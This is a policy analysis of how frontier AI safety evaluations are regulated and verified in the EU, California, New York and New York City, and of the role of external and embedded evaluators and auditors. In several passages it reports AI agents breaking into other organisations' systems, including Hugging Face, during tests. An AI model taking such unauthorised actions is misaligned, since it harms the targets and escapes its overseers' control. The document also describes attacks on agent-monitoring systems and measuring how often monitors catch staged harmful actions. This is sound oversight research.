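A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. If the office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it submits an interim version by the release. The office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The office does not have to approve the report before the release.

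The report covers much of what a validation file would contain. In it, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The developer provides all relevant test results and describes the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any human baselines. It compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when the model is fully elicited. It also attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings.

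For each relevant evaluation, the developer supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These help a reader understand the test but are too few to check a grader's accuracy. If a grader marks 10% of answers wrongly, five random answers will include no grading mistakes about 59% of the time. A reader would need 29 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so the rule's usefulness depends on whether it does.

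Developers must update a report when they have reasonable grounds to think that its justification no longer holds. Such grounds include a serious incident, a material change to the model, or new findings that undermine the external validity of its tests. Reports on the most capable models generally need updating every six months. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that would materially undermine the earlier justification, it must complete a new assessment before users get the changed version. Developers must also log what changed and why whenever they update a report or revise their safety policy. Stelling and colleagues had criticised companies for leaving such logs out.

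The public, including outside researchers, sees much less of the evidence than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

### What the Commission can do, and has done

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can request documents under Article 91 of the Act. The AI Office can run its own evaluation or use independent experts if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Article 92* explains. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Inadequate safety measures can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert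 Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. One set concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

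After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, the Commission sent both companies new questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that the questions had gone out the previous Friday. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

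Under the Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows that its model was involved. It must then investigate the cause and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Because the five-day deadline starts only when the developer knows of the model's involvement, it does little if nobody is looking for incidents. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, so it could not have reported it for about seven months.

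The law may not cover such incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, so experts doubt that it applies. A Commission official argued that it could apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The exemption matters for release decisions because developers run the tests that decide them before the model reaches the market. Even if the exemption holds, the Commission could examine those tests once the model is on sale, because the developer relies on them to show that the released model complies.

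Hardwareluxx reported no finding of a breach and no penalty by mid-October, and neither appears to have followed by early December. Virkkunen said formal investigations were possible. So far the Commission has mainly asked questions, and it does not appear to have publicly judged whether any developer's evaluation was valid.

### Standards in draft

Under Article 55, the Code is a stopgap until there are harmonised European standards. Developers that follow those standards would be presumed to comply. No such standard for evaluating frontier models appears to exist yet. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working mainly on "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, with drafts on risk management, quality management and bias. ISO and IEC, the international bodies that publish the laboratory standard, have been developing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, which includes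 work on red teaming. The Code lets developers rely on international standards as far as these cover its requirements.

The rules for high-risk systems require more disclosure about performance for specific groups of people than the rules for frontier models do. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, when appropriate, its performance for the specific groups on whom the buyer will use it. An employer could therefore learn how a hiring tool performs for older applicants, but a school that buys access to a chatbot has no equivalent right to results for teenagers.

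### State laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test their models, use outside assessors and decide whether to release them. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

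Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The developer must explain in its framework how it takes account of national and international standards, but the law doesn't require its tests to meet any of them. A developer that promised the hypothetical biology gate in its framework would comply by running the test and following the cutoff, even if the questions had little to do with making a weapon. If it had also promised to use a second elicitation team and then didn't, the state could seek a penalty. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less. The developer can also weaken its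 framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

One provision comes closer to requiring valid evaluations: it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that knew its grader missed most harmful answers and still announced that its safeguards had held could have violated this provision. A developer that had never checked the grader would argue that it had acted in good faith, and the case might depend on whether a court considered it reasonable not to check.

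New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. If the auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company that ran an invalid test exactly as its framework specified would still pass.

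The limits on fines matter because safeguards can be expensive. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion saves €100 million by skipping safeguards. The maximum European fine would be €600 million, so the company would save money on average only if the chance of paying that fine were less than one in six. In California, fines would match the €100 million saving only after about a hundred separate violations. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost the company more than either fine, but they usually come after the harm.

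Congress had apparently passed no comparable law by early December 2026, and federal policy on frontier models still relied heavily on voluntary pledges. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

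### New York City's record of enforcement

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

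The audit reports selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, including combinations such as Hispanic women, and compares them with the highest-scoring group's rate. No other instrument in this comparison makes results by group so central. However, the law doesn't require evidence that the tool picks good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would get excellent audit results because it would select every group at about the same rate. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though it risks a discrimination lawsuit.

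For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law by publishing no audit report. Some may not have used software the law covers, and others may have decided that a human had enough say in their hiring for the law not to apply. Because employers make that judgement privately, outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published report is breaking the law.

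In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, the operators misdirected 75% of the calls.

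Rejected applicants rarely know that software assessed them, so complaints were a weak basis for enforcement. Chatbot users would have even more trouble recognising an invalid safety test. Frontier developers are easier to monitor in one respect, since there are few of them and their releases are public. But under the "similarly safe" exemption, as under the city's rule on scope, the company makes the first judgement about whether it needs an outside test. In Europe, it must at least explain that judgement to the regulator.

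### Whether the science is ready for law

Many in the industry think it is too early to prescribe how evaluations should work. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as "relatively nascent", with few organisations able to do rigorous and secure work. It warns that without technical standards, assessors design their studies inconsistently. The forum has an interest in the matter because it represents companies that would have to submit to such assessments, but the AI Security Institute, which has no such interest, took a similar view of the science.

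A detailed law could force developers to keep using a defective benchmark. For example, if a legislature had required SWE-bench Pro in the spring of 2026, developers would have had to use it until the law changed, even after OpenAI found it defective in July.

Others reply that developers already release models based on these tests. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell call for full enforcement, including fines and the removal of models from the market. They point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers report about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results. If governments wait for better science, companies will use the same immature tests in the meantime, with fewer outsiders checking the assumptions.

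*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, accepts that acting early can entrench ineffective policies and that waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. It presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, since companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them while public bodies verify their claims. The report also says that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Until it does, developers' claims will be trusted without much verification.

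The immaturity of the science is a strong argument against writing a particular benchmark, grader or cutoff into law. It is a much weaker argument against requiring a developer to define what its test measures, publish its grader's error rate, record its elicitation methods, and state before testing which result would stop a release. Those duties would still apply if any one benchmark failed, and the failure would come to light sooner. Bank supervisors and the FDA have taken a similar approach, asking companies to justify a model for its purpose without prescribing which model to use.

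Of these instruments, the European Code comes closest to that approach. Its main weakness is that phrases such as "state of the art" and "appropriate" mean little until a regulator rejects an evaluation that falls short. New York City's experience suggests that the regulator also has to look for violations itself, with staff who can tell a sound test from a poor one. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It also plans a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside companies, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

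The table compares what each instrument requires.

| Instrument | Validity of the test | Results by subgroup | Remediation | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and state-of-the-art elicitation; independent evaluators unless exempt | Not required for frontier models | Restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess; no explicit rule on new test items | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall |
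| California, SB 53 | No outside standard; developers describe and follow their own methods | Not required | Report critical incidents; no general duty to retest a repair | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Not required | Report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Annual independent bias audit; no check that the tool predicts job performance | Required by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these | None required after a poor result | $500 to $1,500 per violation, counted daily |

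## External evaluators and auditors: who checks and what follows

The European Code, Illinois's audit rule and many voluntary pledges rely on outsiders to check a developer's work. These outsiders may do any of three jobs: run their own tests on a model, check whether the developer's tests are valid, or audit whether the developer followed its own rules. Good results in one job are weak evidence about the others. For example, a developer can pass a compliance audit even if its tests are invalid.

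### What each job requires

An evaluator who tests a model needs access to it, technical information about it, and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
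| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers ("black-box" access) | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words ("grey-box") | Substantial | A large gain in ability |
| AL3 | Examine the model's internal workings in full and train it further ("white-box") | Comprehensive | A leap in ability, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

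Under this scheme, a test that decides a release could require AL3, but evaluators often get only a few days of black-box access. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who can only send prompts can't find out what further training would bring out, so they can't fully check the elicitation assumption behind an inability argument. Apollo Research (2026) gives evaluation awareness as another reason for white-box access.

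An outsider checking the developer's own tests mainly needs the full validation file and the model's original answers. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, agrees that outside evaluators can help confirm that internal tests measure capability and risk effectively. Building a new test doesn't replace this check, because if the two tests give different results, someone still has to find out which one is wrong.

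A compliance audit may not require access to the model. The auditor reads policies, records of release decisions and incident reports, and interviews staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices, which goes well beyond testing models.

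Developers still run most evaluations themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators work with several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be more of these financial links.

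### What companies did with the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on November 18, 2026, examined whether developers act on what outsiders find. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which the researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own policies.

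They then looked for a response to each of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response had to be a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

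The 86% may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because a company that quietly repaired a fault, or announced a new filter without mentioning the evaluator, would count as not having responded. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154 findings counted as unanswered, they would have dealt with 57% of the significant findings, and the public record would look the same. The study also leaves out findings that evaluators gave to companies in confidence, which companies may fix at a different rate from published ones.

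The coding also involved judgement, since another team might count different responses as "proportionate". Casper co-authored two papers calling for wider access for evaluators, so he is not neutral about the remedy. But these doubts have little effect on the central result, which is that when an outsider reports a serious problem, the public usually can't confirm that anybody fixed it. A company could correct this cheaply by publishing the findings it received, with its response to each and the result of a retest.

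### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access similar to an employee's to internal systems, staff and documents, so they can see private responses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face.

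Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo has an interest here because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but both points hold regardless.

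In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators similar access. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in mid-September, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic has also begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. At OpenAI, the six-day investigation remains the main example of what such access produces.

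Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluators' access produces useful results. For example, the evaluators in the investigation at OpenAI were on site but could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

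Evaluators produce evidence when they use their access to test claims that could turn out to be false. If an embedded evaluator attended meetings for three months, read every document and reported no serious concerns, readers would learn little about whether the company's monitoring works. If the evaluator instead staged 60 harmful actions by AI agents without warning the monitoring team, and the monitors caught 41, readers could estimate that the monitoring catches 68% of such actions, give or take 12 points. They could also argue about whether the staged actions were realistic.

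Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The reports would cover the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer could remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish its plans for carrying out the recommendations and report its progress. These reports would provide much of the information that Casper's team could not find.

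### The White House accord and California's auditor laws

On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. Their pledges included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices, NPR reports. Because of the "or", a company could hire someone for a narrow compliance check and say it had kept its word, even if nobody had examined its tests. The accord is also voluntary, and President Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. A company that never hires an auditor therefore faces no penalty under it.

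California has begun to regulate auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9. Neither requires any company to undergo an audit, despite the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly rules out such a requirement.

Under SB 813, the state can designate an auditor as an "independent verification organization" if the auditor shows expertise in assessing AI risks. An applicant must state which benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The auditor may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The state must have procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and must consider conflicts of interest and failures to follow appropriate standards.

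The other law sets up a registry of auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may conduct a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company they are auditing during the audit, and an earlier version would also have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards. Auditors must decline the work if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Their reports must include the audit's limits and remedies for any deficiencies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

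Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls needed to comply with state law. California's main law on frontier models largely requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so for those models a covered audit would mostly be a compliance check. A previous version of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Amendments on August 24 removed the provisions for writing such standards, along with a proposed state commission. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those changes but still considered a state framework for verification organisations premature.

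An executive order Newsom issued on September 18 sped up the work. The state now has until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, and the registry is due the same year (Mondaq's account gives both May 1 and December 1). A group of experts also had to help the state prepare recommendations by November 16 on embedding these organisations at frontier developers and having them verify safety frameworks and risk assessments. Most of the system has therefore not been built yet. California is stricter about chatbots for children. Another law signed in September requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

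### Who pays the evaluator

Evaluators depend on developers for access, and often for money. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators had told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. An evaluator under this pressure can become useless without lying, by choosing a gentler test or describing an alarming result in milder words.

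Some evaluators disclose such pressures. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but says that access to unreleased models and free or discounted computing power gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that some staff involved in an evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote other companies' use of Anthropic's products. NPR found that the two firms' press releases about the embedded evaluators did not mention this conflict. If the embedded work counted as a covered audit in California, that relationship might disqualify Accenture.

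Developers also control the schedule. OpenAI and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days for evaluating Astra before its release, but SecureBio received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, suggests that evaluators often need at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time available, so a reader who knows only that outsiders tested Astra's biological capabilities would overestimate how much the tests covered.

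Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the market for AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. If each auditor has an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, a developer that hires five and publishes only the most favourable report has a 67% chance of getting a false pass.

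Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Even with such a fund, a developer that chose its own auditor could reward a lenient one with more work, so someone else would have to choose. Developers should also have to disclose every audit they commission, including those they end early.

### Developers' objections

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. An evaluator who can study a model's safety classifiers and train the model further learns a lot about how to get past its safeguards, and a leak of that knowledge could help an attacker. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design. Someone who evaluates models for several companies might also unintentionally reveal one company's methods to another. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly supports outside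 assessments "where appropriate".

In both papers, Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries. Evaluators can work in secure rooms on temporary accounts that log what they do, and accept a waiting period before they join a competitor. Contract templates and a single contact person would reduce the demands on the developer's staff. If a company worries that findings will damage its reputation or lead to lawsuits, a standard contract can settle in advance how the evaluator will publish the findings.

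Security concerns are a strong reason not to give many people white-box access, but a much weaker reason to stop an evaluator from rechecking 300 grades or seeing how long the testers spent on elicitation. They also do not explain why SecureBio had four days instead of 20.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy in systems assurance, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. A rule against every personal connection could leave nobody eligible to do the work. Evaluators could instead disclose their ties and have someone without those ties review the conclusions.

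Tests by outside evaluators can also be poor. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, although newer models can use tools and work on long tasks. A developer that gets a bad result from such a test should be able to challenge it in public. Outside evaluators should keep a validation file too.

### Making a finding bind

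Publication has the longest track record of any mechanism, and the Belfer study is the best evidence of what it achieves on its own. Every finding in the study's sample was public, but few had a documented response. Publication rights are still worth having, because regulators, courts and customers can't act on findings they haven't seen.

Accreditation lets regulators penalize bad auditors, but it does not prevent developers from releasing unsafe models. California, for example, will be able to remove an auditor from its registry and refer the case to the attorney general, but neither step would block the release. An accredited auditor may also use an invalid test unless the accrediting body examines methods as well as qualifications.

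Developers usually face liability after the harm has occurred. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that a previous version of SB 813 would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if its model had been certified. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification and an equally strong reason to prefer a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A clean audit may therefore help the developer, but a report listing faults that the developer never repaired could help the person suing. No court appears to have applied the clause yet.

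An insurer would have its own money at stake, as a bank does when it checks its lending models. It could charge more to cover a release if no second team had attempted elicitation. This should work best for common harms, because insurers can learn from past claims. Catastrophes have produced hardly any claims, and a policy with a $1 billion limit costs the insurer the same whether the damage is $1 billion or $200 billion.

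Buyers can also set conditions. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that American public law, including government procurement rules, already authorizes agencies to require rigorous, ongoing evaluation. A hospital system or school district could ask for evaluation results in the languages its patients or pupils speak before signing a contract. A buyer that refuses a contract can't stop the developer from selling the model to someone else.

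Only a veto or a mandatory pause directly stops a release. The US government may already have a similar power. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes an unpublished federal framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, says almost nobody knows what is in it, and a records request produced 132 pages that revealed very little. If his account is right, outsiders can't judge whether the tests behind those decisions are valid.

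Giving the veto to the evaluator would give a developer even more reason to hire someone agreeable, and an evaluator that wrongly blocked a safe model could cost the company a great deal. The paper on embedded assessments proposes escalation instead. A senior employee responsible for safety must answer each finding, serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, and a government body hears about the worst cases if everything else fails. Without a deadline, though, a company could release the model while the board was still considering the finding.

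A developer could agree before testing that certain findings will automatically delay a release. For example, if an evaluator showed that a model could do a dangerous task it was thought incapable of, the release would be delayed until a body with no stake in it had reviewed the evidence. That body, not the evaluator, would decide whether to restore the schedule or require a repair and a retest.

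If such a rule becomes law, companies may do only the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that this tends to happen when companies undergo an assessment only to satisfy a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent evaluations that are only for show. Both may be right, depending on what the law requires. A requirement to delay a release can't be met only for show, unlike a requirement to hire an auditor, which a company can satisfy by filing a report that nobody reads.
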